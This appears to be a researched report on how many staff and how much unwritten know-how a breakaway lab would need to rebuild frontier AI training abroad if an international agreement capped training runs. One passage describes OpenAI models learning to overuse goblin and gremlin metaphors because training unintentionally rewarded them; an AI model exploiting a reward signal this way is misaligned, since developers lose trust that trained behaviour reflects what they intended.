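# How many people, and how much unwritten know-how, it would take to rebuild a frontier AI lab abroad

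## What a breakaway lab would have to rebuild

A frontier AI lab is a company or institute that trains AI models about as capable as the best in existence at the time. Examples are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some researchers and politicians want governments to cap or stop this work by international agreement, because they fear that AI much more capable than people could escape human control. Such an agreement would bind only the countries that join it, so experienced staff could move to a country that has not joined and start again there. The agreement's value depends partly on how many of them it would take to rebuild a lab, what unwritten knowledge they would need, and how long the work would last.

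### The scenario

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods, has drafted such an agreement in detail. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, whose members would allow no training run above 10^24 FLOP. (A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single addition or multiplication; the total measures compute, the computing power that goes into a model.) Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring. The cap is below the roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 that is already well behind the frontier. Members would also outlaw research that makes training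 more efficient and would normally refuse to sell AI chips to any country outside the agreement.

No government has adopted anything like this. In November 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should take part in military decisions that involve AI, but US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the agreement did not change the two countries' competition, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported the same month that Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

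Suppose the agreement exists, and some of the people whose work it has ended move to a country outside it and found a new lab (a "breakaway lab"). They would come from a small pool. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, and think that a few hundred of them are critical to frontier development.

China's recent experience suggests that governments struggle to keep AI talent at home. In 2026 Beijing banned the export of AI technologies, including frontier models and source code, and for a time barred the founders of Manus, an AI start-up, from leaving the country. Founders still relocate to Singapore, some with little more than an idea, according to the Hindustan Times article *China's AI entrepreneurs are trying to leave the country*. Manus is not a frontier lab, and these founders are seeking American capital rather than trying to escape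 a cap on training. The case is evidence that people can leave, but not much evidence of what they could build abroad.

### How a lab makes a model

Today's leading models are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training software sets the weights in stages.

Staff first gather text, computer code and images, mostly from the web, remove duplicates and junk, and decide in what proportions to mix the rest. Pre-training follows and is usually the largest single stage. The model predicts what comes next in a stretch of text, and the software compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. Thousands of chips repeat this over trillions of words for weeks or months.

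A pre-trained model can continue almost any text, but it is a poor assistant. In post-training, the lab makes it useful by training it on examples of good answers, then applying reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the software strengthens behaviour that earns a high score. The score may come from human raters or from an automatic check, such as whether a program runs. Throughout, staff measure the model on standard tasks, look for dangerous abilities and odd failures, and often go back a stage to fix what they find.

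The final training run, the one that yields the released model, costs less than its fame suggests. Jean-Stanislas Denain and Cheryl Wu, who write for the research institute Epoch AI, use a simple conversion in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (2026):

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak chip speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

A training run exactly at the cap of 10^24 operations would take about 1.1 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, or a thousand chips for some 47 days. It would cost a little over $2 million, which many start-ups could afford. These figures assume a price of $2 per chip-hour and utilisation of 25%, meaning that the chip reaches a quarter of its peak speed of about 10^15 operations a second in practice. Both values are within the ranges that Denain and Wu assume.

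A breakaway lab could less easily afford the work that comes before the final training run. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024, about $500 million out of $5 billion. The figures were 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies that had just published their accounts to go public. The remainder paid for trial runs at various scales, artificial training data, and models that the companies never released. Most of this is experiment compute, which is compute spent on trials rather than the final run.

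Labs spend so much on trials because results from a small model don't reliably predict how a large one will behave. A change to the training method may help at a thousandth of full scale but do nothing, or do harm, at full scale, so labs have to try it at several sizes to know whether the benefit lasts. Before the expensive final run, they also check that changes still work in medium-scale trials, which Epoch AI and others call de-risking runs, because a mistake in the final run could waste months.

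There is only weak evidence that a lab following others needs fewer trials, although it ought to, since it can learn from papers, rumours and rivals' models which ideas are worth the money. MiniMax's higher share fits the idea, but Z.ai's does not, and nearly 40% of MiniMax's estimated training cost comes from one uncertain guess about the video model Hailuo 02. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%, close to the other two companies. Denain and Wu call the result inconclusive and add that they measured spending. Chips sit idle more often during experiments, so experiments' share of the actual operations may be smaller.

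Unlike MiniMax, a breakaway lab would have some staff who had watched the frontier labs' experiments from inside, including the failures. If they remember that an idea did not work at scale, the lab would not have to pay to test it again. The saving depends on how much of their old lab's experience they can take with them.

### What can travel

A frontier lab consists of compute, people, code, data, weights and know-how, and these differ greatly in how they can be moved abroad. Know-how here means all the practical knowledge that goes into building a model, written or not.

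| Part of the lab | Carry in the head | Copy | Buy | Build again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | No | No | Yes, if someone will sell or rent to a non-member | Only with a chip industry |
| People | They are the carriers | No | Yes, by hiring | Slowly, by teaching newcomers |
| Code | The design, not the lines | Yes, usually by theft | In part; many tools are free | Yes |
| Data | The recipe for choosing and mixing it | Yes, but the files are huge | Yes, from publishers and contractors | Yes, much of it from the web |
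| Weights | No | Yes | Open weights are free to download | Yes, by training a model |
| Know-how | Yes | Only the written part | By hiring those who have it | Yes, by experiment |

People leaving to start a breakaway lab could not carry useful amounts of compute with them. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI alone has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. Under the draft agreement, a breakaway lab could not count on buying any. It might still rent chips remotely in member countries, but inspectors would be monitoring those chips for forbidden training. Its host country could not easily make its own chips either. Scher and colleagues point out that the Taiwanese company TSMC produces around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and that a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines that print them. They suggest that a country building the necessary infrastructure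 from nothing might need a decade or more. The lab would be more likely to get chips that leak past the controls. The US has restricted chip sales to China since 2022, but Hindustan Times describes large quantities reaching Chinese clients anyway, through leasing and smuggling.

An employee with access could copy a lab's code, data and weights, though this would be a crime in most countries. A breakaway lab could replace some of them without theft. A good engineer who helped to write a training system can write another, probably a cleaner one, and would have to rewrite much of it anyway if the new lab used a different make of chip. Much of the data is public. Several developers publish open weights, such as those of DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which anyone can download, run and train further.

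A lab with a copy of a strong model's weights can use and adjust the model, but it would still lack much of what it needs to train a better one. The weights contain no record of the data mixture, the failed trials, or the reasons for the choices that worked.

### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Philosophers call the knowledge missing from a lab's files tacit knowledge, meaning what people use but have not written down, and in some cases cannot. The term comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher. His book *The Tacit Dimension*, published in the 1960s and reissued by the University of Chicago Press in 2009, starts from the observation that "we can know more than we can tell."

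Polanyi's standard example is riding a bicycle. A person can ride well for years without knowing how she keeps her balance, or with a wrong idea of how she does it. Polanyi (1962) argues in *Tacit Knowing* that even people who teach others to ride cannot put the whole skill into words. Their instructions always leave a gap, which the pupil closes by trying until it works, and what she discovers then is something the teacher could not have told her. Slow-motion study of the movements helps a little, but someone who has learned each movement separately still has to discover how they fit together.

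The sociologist Harry Collins (2010), in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, distinguishes three kinds of unwritten knowledge. The distinction matters for a breakaway lab because not all of them have to be learned through long apprenticeship. Relational knowledge is unwritten only because of how people relate to one another, as when one side keeps a secret or an expert doesn't realise what a newcomer needs to hear. The other two kinds are hard to write down. Somatic knowledge is what bodies can do, such as balancing on a bicycle. Collective knowledge belongs to a community rather than to any one member. An example is the sense of how to behave on a bicycle in traffic, which differs from city to city and which people pick up by living there.

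In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to two reviewers, Collins says the kinds of tacit knowledge usually occur together and feel the same to the learner, which makes them hard to sort neatly. Outsiders can get even relational knowledge, which is tacit "for no deep reason", only through contact with someone who has it, until that person spells it out. He had seen this in his early study of scientists learning to build a new kind of laser. He also holds that a scientist could in principle put somatic knowledge, such as how to ride a bicycle, into words, even if the cyclist could not, and that only collective knowledge is beyond explanation for the foreseeable future.

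Somatic knowledge can hardly matter much in an AI lab, since the work is done at a keyboard. Much of the rest looks relational. An ex-employee could explain in an afternoon which settings kept a large run stable, or which data source turned out to be harmful, if someone asked the right question. One well-placed person may be enough to pass on this kind of knowledge. An experienced team's judgement is a harder case. It includes knowing which surprising results to trust, when to stop a run that looks wrong, and whose doubts to take seriously. If that judgement is collective in Collins's sense, a single defector has only part of it, and the breakaway lab needs a group of people who have worked together. The number of people it needs therefore depends on how much of the knowledge is relational and how much is collective. That is hard to judge from outside, because an outsider is equally stuck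 without either kind.

### A fixed target and a moving one

How long rebuilding takes also depends on the goal. A breakaway lab might aim for a fixed level, such as that of the best model that existed when its founders left, or for the frontier, which normally keeps advancing.

Even in a toy calculation, catching a moving frontier takes much longer than reaching a stationary one. If a breakaway lab starts D months of frontier progress behind, and the frontier advances at speed g while the lab advances at speed r, the lab catches up after D ÷ (r − g) months. With a 12-month gap, a frontier speed of 1 and a lab that is 50% faster (r = 1.5), that takes 24 months. If the frontier stands still (g = 0), the same lab needs 8 months. A lab that is only as fast as the leaders (r = 1) never catches the moving frontier, but it reaches a stationary one in 12 months. These numbers are invented, but the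 pattern does not depend on them.

In practice, followers are chasing a frontier that keeps advancing. They are often fast followers, labs that reach a capability level some months after another lab has shown it is possible, a delay called their lag. The frontier's lead at any fixed level is short, and Epoch AI expects capabilities that appear there to be widely available in less than a year. Keeping level with the leaders is harder. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) lists three ways for a lab with little compute to make up ground, and only one of them, inventing better methods than the leaders, could take it past them. Copying the leaders' methods and training on the outputs of their models (often loosely called distillation) mainly help it to catch up. Even a lab that understood a rival's new model on the day of release would need perhaps three months to train its own, and the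 rival would keep improving in the meantime.

An agreement that halts frontier development would remove this difficulty. Members could keep running their existing models, but no one would be training better ones, so the best model at the date of signing would stay the best. A breakaway lab could spend three months training a model without falling further behind. Its staff would also know from the start that their goal was possible, because others had already reached it.

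A breakaway lab could also gain over time from rising algorithmic efficiency, the amount of capability a lab gets from each unit of compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given capability fall threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 4 × 10^24 FLOP today would take 10^24 after about fifteen months, and a lab with a fixed stock of chips would triple its effective compute (compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) every year. This is why the draft agreement restricts research as well as the size of training runs. With a cap alone, capabilities would keep rising under the agreement, and any hidden lab would benefit from the published improvements. With the research stopped too, a breakaway lab would have to find most of the improvements itself. The threefold rate reflects the work of a whole competing field, and there is little reason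 to expect a few hundred exiles to match it.

A halt also has to cover developers who are already close to the frontier. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that if China paused as well, the next closest developer elsewhere would probably need a couple of years. Those companies already have staff and chips. A breakaway lab would start with some of the staff it needs and possibly no chips, though its people might know more than those companies do about how the best models were made.

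The founders could rely on memory and the example of existing models only until they reached the old frontier. To go further, they would need to test many ideas at scale and pay for the ones that fail, as the leading labs did before the halt.

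## The unwritten know-how behind a large training run

The founders' memory would matter more at some stages of the work than at others. Published papers and free software already cover much of the work. Other parts depend on knowledge that is secret but easy to explain, which Collins calls relational knowledge, and the rest depends on judgement.

The best public account of a frontier training run is about GPT-4.5, a very large model that OpenAI released in February 2025. OpenAI published almost nothing about how it built the model, and *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big* lists its size, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed. But in an April 2025 video, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, interviewed three of the people responsible for it: Alex Paino, who ran the machine-learning side of pre-training, Amin Tootoonchian, the chief systems architect, and Daniel Selsam, who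 works on data efficiency. According to Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, machine-generated notes that quote the recording, the project started about two years earlier, when OpenAI knew that a big new cluster (a large group of linked chips) was coming. OpenAI prepared for about a year before training began. The model took hundreds of people and almost all of OpenAI's effort.

An older but far more detailed record comes from Meta. In 2022 its researchers built OPT-175B, a model with 175 billion weights that they meant to match OpenAI's GPT-3. Meta announced in *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* that it was releasing all its development notes, including the full logbook of the run.

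### Choosing the data

Researchers have described in detail the main steps of cleaning web text. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) explain in *OPT* how they assembled about 180 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) for Meta's model. They removed near-duplicate documents and kept only the longest chain of comments from each Reddit thread, which cut the Reddit text by about two-thirds. They also dropped parts of the Pile, a public text collection, partly because trials on a model with 1.3 billion weights suggested that those parts made training unstable.

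Data that looks good can also make a model worse. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), a guide from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and trains small ones of its own, gives the example of arXiv, a huge archive of scientific papers. Training on arXiv can hurt small models because the papers use a narrow academic style, even though one would expect it to make them better at science. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* gives the exact data mixtures for the company's own model.

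Frontier labs keep their data mixtures secret, but the main proportions and filters would probably fit in a short document, and someone who had worked on them could write the outline from memory. A sense of which change to try next, and the patience to keep trying, are harder to bring along. In Interconnects' *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)*, Nathan Lambert, who worked on Tülu 3, an open post-training project at the Allen Institute for AI, names compute as the project's main bottleneck and people willing to "constantly grind on new data experiments" as the next one.

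### Small trials and scaling laws

The first trials are very small. SmolLM3 has 3 billion weights and was trained on 11 trillion tokens, but most of its trials used a model with 1 billion weights and 45 billion tokens, according to the *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025). The number of operations in a run is roughly proportional to weights times tokens, so each of these trials took about a 700th as much computation as the final run.

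To predict the large model from the small ones, researchers use scaling laws, which are formulas for how a model's error falls as compute grows. A simple version is:

L(C) = L₀ + a × C^(−b)

L is the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token. C is the compute, and L₀ is the part of the loss that no amount of compute would remove. A lab estimates a and b from small runs and uses them to predict the loss of a large run.

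A lab that compares two methods also needs to know how fast each one improves. In this invented example, the figures are the loss above L₀:

| Compute (FLOP) | Old method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 10^22 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| 10^23 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| 10^24 | 0.51 | 0.54 |

The new method is 5% better in the smallest trial but about 6% worse at full scale, because its loss falls by 17% with each tenfold increase in compute while the old method's falls by 20%. A lab that ran only the smallest trial would adopt the new method, but one that also ran the second would see the advantage shrinking and be suspicious.

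The formulas are public, but each lab's values of a and b, and its list of changes that shrink in this way, are not. An employee could copy either onto a page. It takes judgement to decide how small a trial can be before its result means nothing, and what to measure. OpenAI's engineers said their best test is how well a model predicts the company's internal code, because that code has never been public and so no model has trained on it. People who left could take this idea with them, but they would need another large body of good text that no model had trained on.

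### De-risking runs

Before GPT-4.5's final run, OpenAI made several very large trial runs. According to *Behind GPT-4.5* (Hamamoto, 2026), an AI-assisted article about the recording, the engineers began with GPT-4's known configuration, added changes one at a time, and checked that each still helped as the scale grew. Six to nine months before the launch, one such run tested whether the model's design and the computing system worked efficiently together.

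The principle is public, and Hugging Face states it as a rule: "Never change anything unless you've tested that it helps." The rule doesn't prevent every mistake. Hugging Face restarted a SmolLM3 run after a trillion tokens, about a tenth of the eventual total. Meta's engineers had similar trouble with OPT, and they discussed the limits of applying results from small experiments to larger runs in a talk at @Scale, an engineering conference.

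Staff also have to decide when to stop testing, because more testing delays the model but too little puts the whole run at risk. The notes by Deciphr AI quote an OpenAI engineer as saying, "We almost always go into a launch with a lot of unresolved issues." No document could list in advance which issues are safe to leave, so the people who decide rely on their experience of earlier launches.

### Keeping the chips working together

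A large run spreads one model over thousands of chips, usually graphics processors (GPUs). At each step, every chip works out its share of the adjustments to the model and then waits for the others, so a single failure can stop the whole run. Staff therefore regularly save copies of the model, called checkpoints. When a machine breaks, they replace it and resume from the latest checkpoint.

Failures become more frequent as the cluster grows. In two months of training on 992 GPUs, Zhang and colleagues restarted the run by hand at least 35 times because of hardware faults, replaced more than 100 machines, and had an estimated 70 or more automatic restarts. Together, that is about one restart every 14 hours. At the same failure rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would stop about every eight minutes and get hardly any work done. Newer hardware and software may well do better, but the methods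 of 2022 would not work on a cluster of that size.

Engineers have since turned much of this work into software. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter (2024)* describes developers taking turns on call because the usual training software could not recover from failures by itself. *HLAT* (2024) reports that the system used to build its models on Amazon's Trainium chips was up and training 77.83% of the time without automatic recovery, and 98.81% of the time with software that replaced faulty machines and restarted the run. The same job would take about 27% longer without that software. By August 2026, Argonne National Laboratory (2026) was teaching newcomers about automatic restarts in a training course, with lessons from real runs on its own supercomputers.

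A small team can now keep a few hundred chips running. For K2, an open model with 65 billion weights, engineers used 480 GPUs in 60 machines and kept four more machines in reserve. *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports that hardware broke almost every week, and each time the engineers swapped in a spare and restarted.

Public software helps less at the scale of GPT-4.5. Tootoonchian said that the system OpenAI had used for GPT-4 could not have trained the newer model. No single cluster was big enough, so his team had to spread the run over several and change how the system tracked its state. Hamamoto writes that the result was close to the limit of what the team could keep running. Frontier labs keep their code for this secret, but a departing engineer would know how it works and could write something similar.

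Knowledge of a particular cluster's faults is much less portable. OpenAI's engineers found that new hardware fails often at first and much less later, as staff learn its weaknesses. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), which describes a family of open models, also says that starting on a brand-new cluster made faulty chips more likely. A breakaway lab would start in this early period, possibly with a mix of smuggled chips that its engineers had never used.

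### Noticing and repairing a bad run

A run can also go wrong while every machine is working. The usual sign is a loss spike, when the loss jumps after falling steadily and then fails to recover. Google's PaLM, a large model from 2022, had about twenty, according to *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026). Each time, its engineers went back to an earlier checkpoint and skipped some of the data.

Zhang and colleagues had the same trouble with OPT. They found that a run would recover if they lowered the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, and restarted from an earlier checkpoint. They noticed that the loss tended to diverge when the values in the model's last layer surged and a scaling factor, which keeps very small numbers from being rounded to zero, collapsed. They therefore restarted from checkpoints where the factor had not yet collapsed and after which the last layer's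 values would fall. They also tried a simpler method of adjusting the weights, but switched back when progress stalled. Resetting the scaling factor fixed only some of the divergences.

Anyone can now read these remedies for free, but it is harder to teach someone to notice in time that something is wrong. One of the GPT-4.5 engineers compared watching a run to "reading tea leaves", and the team estimated that when something looks really bad, it turns out fine about half the time. Pausing a healthy run on 100,000 chips for a day would cost nearly $5 million at the $2 per chip-hour that Denain and Wu assume, while letting a broken run continue can waste weeks. OpenAI's Mark Chen told Big Technology that stopping a run, diagnosing it and restarting is normal for all of the company's foundation models, not just GPT-4.5.

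The engineers' best story is about a fault in torch.sum, a basic function that adds up numbers in PyTorch, the free software that most labs use to build neural networks. The run crashed only once every hundred or thousand steps, rarely enough to ignore, and several other symptoms seemed unrelated. The team listed possible causes and voted on them, and the real one got the fewest votes. For some unusual data, torch.sum followed a path through the code that few other programs reached, and there it read the wrong part of the computer's memory. One fix removed all the symptoms. Weights & Biases, which makes software for tracking training runs, describes the fault as the source of silent errors, where the results are wrong but nothing warns the user.

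The experts found this bug because they refused to accept unexplained crashes and had built tools that distinguish a bad chip from bad code. Their intuition did not lead them to it, since they had ranked the true cause last. A breakaway lab could insist on explaining every crash from its first day, but it would need longer to rebuild the tools.

### Post-training and evaluation

Lambert's account of Tülu 3 in Interconnects describes a post-training project that ran from mid-July to 21 November 2024 and built on Meta's open Llama 3.1 models. The team used between 100 and 600 GPUs at a time and evaluated about 1,000 checkpoints. At least 80% of the experiments used the model with 8 billion weights, about 19% used the one with 70 billion, and only a handful used the one with 405 billion. Lambert says that results now carry over to larger models very well, which makes post-training easier for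 a newcomer than pre-training. Switching to a different base model is harder than moving to a larger one.

He also says his Tülu team tracked about 10 evaluations, while frontier labs track hundreds, and he thinks good practice for balancing so many is far from settled.

The general methods of reinforcement learning are public, but labs keep their environments and graders private. Environments are the simulated tasks a model practises on, and graders score its attempts. Josh McGrath of OpenAI discussed this work in Latent Space's *From GPT-4.1 to 5.1* (2025). The episode's description attributes recent progress to better data and more trustworthy scores, and gives little credit to new optimisation methods. Another lab could in principle copy or rewrite the environments and graders. Judging whether to trust a score depends partly on experience, and even experienced people get it wrong.

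While training its models to have an optional "Nerdy" personality, OpenAI unknowingly gave especially high rewards for metaphors about creatures, and the models began to mention goblins and gremlins. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s ‘goblin’ problem*, the habit began with GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, when a safety researcher noticed it. OpenAI found that ChatGPT was using the word "goblin" 175% more often. The habit grew stronger in GPT-5.4 and again in GPT-5.5, and OpenAI did not publish an explanation until 30 April 2026. If the leading lab needed months and several releases to deal with a fault this visible, a new lab should expect to miss subtler ones.

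### Why it pays to know what failed

People have written down much more about training since Meta opened its logbook. *Resources* (2024) lists public logbooks from 2021 to 2023, such as those of BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights. Hugging Face's playbook covers the whole process, including bugs and false starts. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the data, code and training logs of its Olmo models. Marin, a project that began at Stanford, runs its experiments in public, even the ones that fail. A newcomer who read all this would avoid many of the mistakes made in 2022.

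But these records mostly describe models well below the frontier, and polished papers leave a lot out. Lewis Tunstall, one of the playbook's authors, says in the abstract of his lecture *The Secrets to Training World-Class LLMs* that most of the decisions that really mattered never reach the final paper. Failed ideas are the most obvious omission, and a small example shows roughly how much it helps to remember them.

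Suppose a lab has 20 candidate changes to its training method, and 3 of them will still help at full scale, but nobody knows which. A small trial uses 1 unit of compute, a medium one 10 and a large one 100. All 20 changes get a small trial. Ten look promising and get a medium trial, five of those still look promising and get a large one, and three of those prove to help. The lab has made 35 runs and used 20 + 100 + 500 = 620 units. Someone who already knew the three useful changes would need only three large runs, or 300 units, to confirm that they work on a new lab's system. That is 32 fewer runs and 320 fewer units.

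Most of the saving comes from knowing about the two ideas that passed the small and medium trials but failed the large one. A colleague who remembered only those two failures would still save 222 units, more than a third of the budget. The numbers are invented, but as long as large trials use far more of the budget than small ones, late failures will use more of it than early ones.

A paper that named the three winners would help an outsider almost as much with these 20 changes. She is worse off with the next 20, because if no paper mentions an idea, she cannot tell whether nobody has tried it or several labs tried it and gave up, while a former employee may know. But Hugging Face warns that the parts of a training method often interact in complicated ways, so an idea that failed with the old lab's data and chips might work with the new lab's. Founders who trusted their memory completely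 would miss some of these ideas.

### Deep knowledge or tedious work

People who know the field disagree about how hard all this is to rebuild. *What It Takes to Compete in AI with the Latent Space Podcast* (Schneider and Hauser, 2024) is an interview with Shawn Wang and Alessio Fanelli, who host a podcast for AI engineers. Jordan Schneider asked them whether a government that stole GPT-4's weights and read OpenAI's emails for a few months would have all it needed. Wang thought not, because training extremely large models takes "hard-won expertise" in managing clusters, some of it specific to one company's data centre. Fanelli added that the skills are spread over many people, and that someone who leaves with a unique idea may lack the colleagues and systems to use it. They also pointed out that no open model had come close to GPT-4 two years after its training ended, but open models overtook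 the original GPT-4 within months of the interview.

Better evidence for the "deep" side comes from companies that had money, chips and talent and still struggled. Lambert writes in Interconnects that Google took longer than its rivals to organise its training teams well, and that Meta, judging by the gaps between its releases, still seemed to be looking for the right culture. In his view, adding people to a big organisation raises the risk that good research never gets combined into one good model. A few people have to make the final decisions about architecture and data, and he thinks this work cannot be scaled. He based his advice partly on private conversations with leaders at frontier labs, which nobody else can check.

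However, the labour needed has fallen quickly. Dozens of contributors worked for a year to build the software and data for BLOOM. Hugging Face now estimates that two or three people with enough compute could probably pre-train a model like Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024. OpenAI's engineers guessed that five to ten people could retrain GPT-4 with the company's current systems. The torch.sum story also fits this view, since patient searching solved a problem that experts had misjudged by intuition.

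Neither estimate comes from anyone having done it. Hugging Face's own recent models are small, and OpenAI's figure assumes OpenAI's code and clusters, which a breakaway lab would not have. The two sides are also partly talking about different tasks. Lambert thinks pushing the frontier takes ten times the resources of repeating well-documented work. To rebuild the best model available when an agreement took effect, a breakaway lab would have to repeat work that nobody had documented publicly. People who had done that work could supply much of the missing detail from memory, which would bring the task closer to the tedious work of repeating something well documented. Going beyond that model would need the scarcer skills that Lambert describes.

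This know-how becomes less useful with time, and the most specific parts do so fastest. Knowing about the torch.sum bug is no longer useful because engineers have fixed it. Restarting runs by hand was an essential skill in 2022, but two years later software did most of that job. Fanelli made the same point about theft, noting that GPT-4 had finished training two years before the interview, so a thief would already be two years behind.

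GPT-4.5 aged quickly too. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's paper on the model first called it "not a frontier model", a line the company deleted hours later. It also reported that GPT-4.5 would be the last model OpenAI built with its old pre-training method. The general skill lasted much longer. OpenAI has since published measurements of how well its base models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, predict unseen code. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes these measurements as evidence that pre-training continues to improve. An engineer who learned pre-training on GPT-4.5 would have had plenty of use for that skill afterwards, even though many details had changed.

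If an agreement halted frontier development, the know-how would go out of date more slowly because nobody would be replacing the methods, but the people who have it would get out of practice. Hugging Face says teams learn training by doing it, and expects a team that trains a model every quarter to improve much faster than one that trains once a year. Researchers who left five years after a halt would not have managed a large training run for five years.

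## How many people it took to build existing models

Hundreds of people worked on GPT-4.5, but a company of about 30 has since trained a large model. The best public record of how many people a model takes is the list of names in its developer's technical report. The table shows the number of names on each list, the compute used in the final training run, and how the model compared with others at release.

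The counts for the first five models come from reports by OpenAI, Meta, Google and the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with the longer lists rounded. The other three come from *Olmo 3* (Bhagia, Rangapur and colleagues, 2025), *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) and *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026). Some of the compute figures rely on a rule of thumb that training takes about six operations per weight per token. Trinity Large has 400 billion weights, but it is a mixture-of-experts model and uses only about 13 billion of them for each token. It trained on 17 trillion tokens, so its run took about 6 × 13 billion × 17 trillion = 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third above the cap in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues.

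| Model | Date | Final run (FLOP) | People credited | Standing at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 31 | At the frontier |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | About 2 × 10^25 (Epoch AI's estimate) | About 280 | At the frontier |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | Over 500, of whom over 200 core | Near GPT-4's level, 16 months later |
| Gemini 2.5 (Google) | March 2025 | Undisclosed | Over 3,000 | At the frontier |
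| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI) | July 2025 | About 3 × 10^24 | Over 150 | Among the best open models, months behind the best closed ones |
| Olmo 3 (Allen Institute for AI) | Late 2025 | About 10^24 | At least 35, in four technical roles | Well behind |
| INTELLECT-3 (Prime Intellect) | Late 2025 | Post-training only, on up to 512 chips | 22 | Level with larger open models on some tests |
| Trinity Large (Arcee AI) | January 2026 | 1.3 × 10^24 | 66, in three companies | Near an open model from six months earlier |

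### What the credit lists count

The number of names grew from 31 to more than 3,000 partly because the work became harder and partly because companies credited more of the people involved. GPT-4's list has headings for legal, communications and finance staff, as well as for the people who monitored the training run. Google's list covers a whole family of models and a large part of the organisation behind them. Meta separates core contributors from the rest, but each company decides who counts as core.

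A much smaller group trains the model. Lambert writes in Interconnects that core language-modelling teams stay small even as AI companies grow. He thinks it is easy to add people to gather data, write evaluations or build products, because much of that work doesn't depend on the details of the model. A long credit list may therefore reflect the work of selling a model to millions of people, which a breakaway lab would not have to do at first.

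Credit lists also leave people out, and Trinity Large is the clearest case because its developers described who did what. Lucas Atkins, Arcee's chief technology officer, said in Interconnects' *Arcee AI goes all-in on open models* that 13 people there worked on the model every day. Sirovatka and colleagues credit 29 people at Arcee, nearly all of the 30 staff reported in VentureBeat's *Arcee's U.S.-made open source Trinity Large and 10T-checkpoint offer rare look*. They also credit seven people at Prime Intellect, which managed the chips, and 30 at DatologyAI, which prepared all the pre-training data. The total is therefore 13, 29 or 66 people, depending on whether it includes only Arcee's daily contributors, everyone credited at Arcee, or the two partner companies as well.

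Besides filtering web pages, the data company, DatologyAI, generated over 8 trillion tokens of artificial text and code, mostly by having models rewrite good documents in other forms. A lab that lists only its own staff leaves this work out. Even the full list of 66 people omits those who made the chips and ran the data centre, as well as the volunteers and companies behind the free training software. But some of DatologyAI's 30 people may have spent only a few days on the project.

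INTELLECT-3 credits even fewer people, 22, but Prime Intellect did only the post-training, starting from a model that the Chinese company Z.ai had already pre-trained. All seven of the Prime Intellect people credited on Trinity Large are also on INTELLECT-3's list, so adding up credit lists to estimate the world's supply of experienced people would count them twice.

Contributor lists also go out of date quickly. *A.X K1 Technical Report* (Cheon, Cho and colleagues, 2026) credits 25 core contributors and 35 others for a large Korean model. Ten of those 60 had changed employer by the time the report appeared.

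### How close the small teams came

Of the models in the table with fewer than 100 names, only GPT-3 was at the frontier when it came out. Atkins said Arcee aimed at the base version of Z.ai's GLM 4.5, an open model from July 2025, because a model takes about six months to build and nobody can know what will be competitive by then. Sirovatka and colleagues report that Trinity Large's base version is competitive with GLM 4.5's. But the first public chat version scored only 24% on the 2025 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics contest, while INTELLECT-3 scored 88%. Arcee had used most of its chip time for pre-training and had little left for post-training. Atkins told Interconnects that a later, unfinished version with more reinforcement learning was scoring in the mid-80s.

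Money explains at least part of the gap to the frontier. Arcee says it spent $20 million on four models in six months, including salaries and data. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent 25 times that in 2024 on final training runs alone. Nobody has given a team of 30 a frontier lab's chips and published the result, so the table can't show how much of the gap came from having few people.

### Could ten people retrain GPT-4?

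In the April 2025 video about GPT-4.5, OpenAI's engineers estimated that five to ten people could now retrain GPT-4. The quotation in Deciphr AI's notes shows that Altman's "hundreds of people" referred to GPT-4.5, although people often compare that figure with the estimate for GPT-4. The closest figure to a headcount for GPT-4 itself is its credit list, which names about 280 people, including lawyers. The labour needed has surely fallen a lot, but by less than comparing 280 with ten suggests.

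The ten people in the estimate would also have OpenAI's training software and data, and other staff would keep the clusters running. They would already know which design works, so they could skip nearly all the trial runs. In the invented example of 20 candidate changes, that knowledge alone cut the number of runs from 35 to three.

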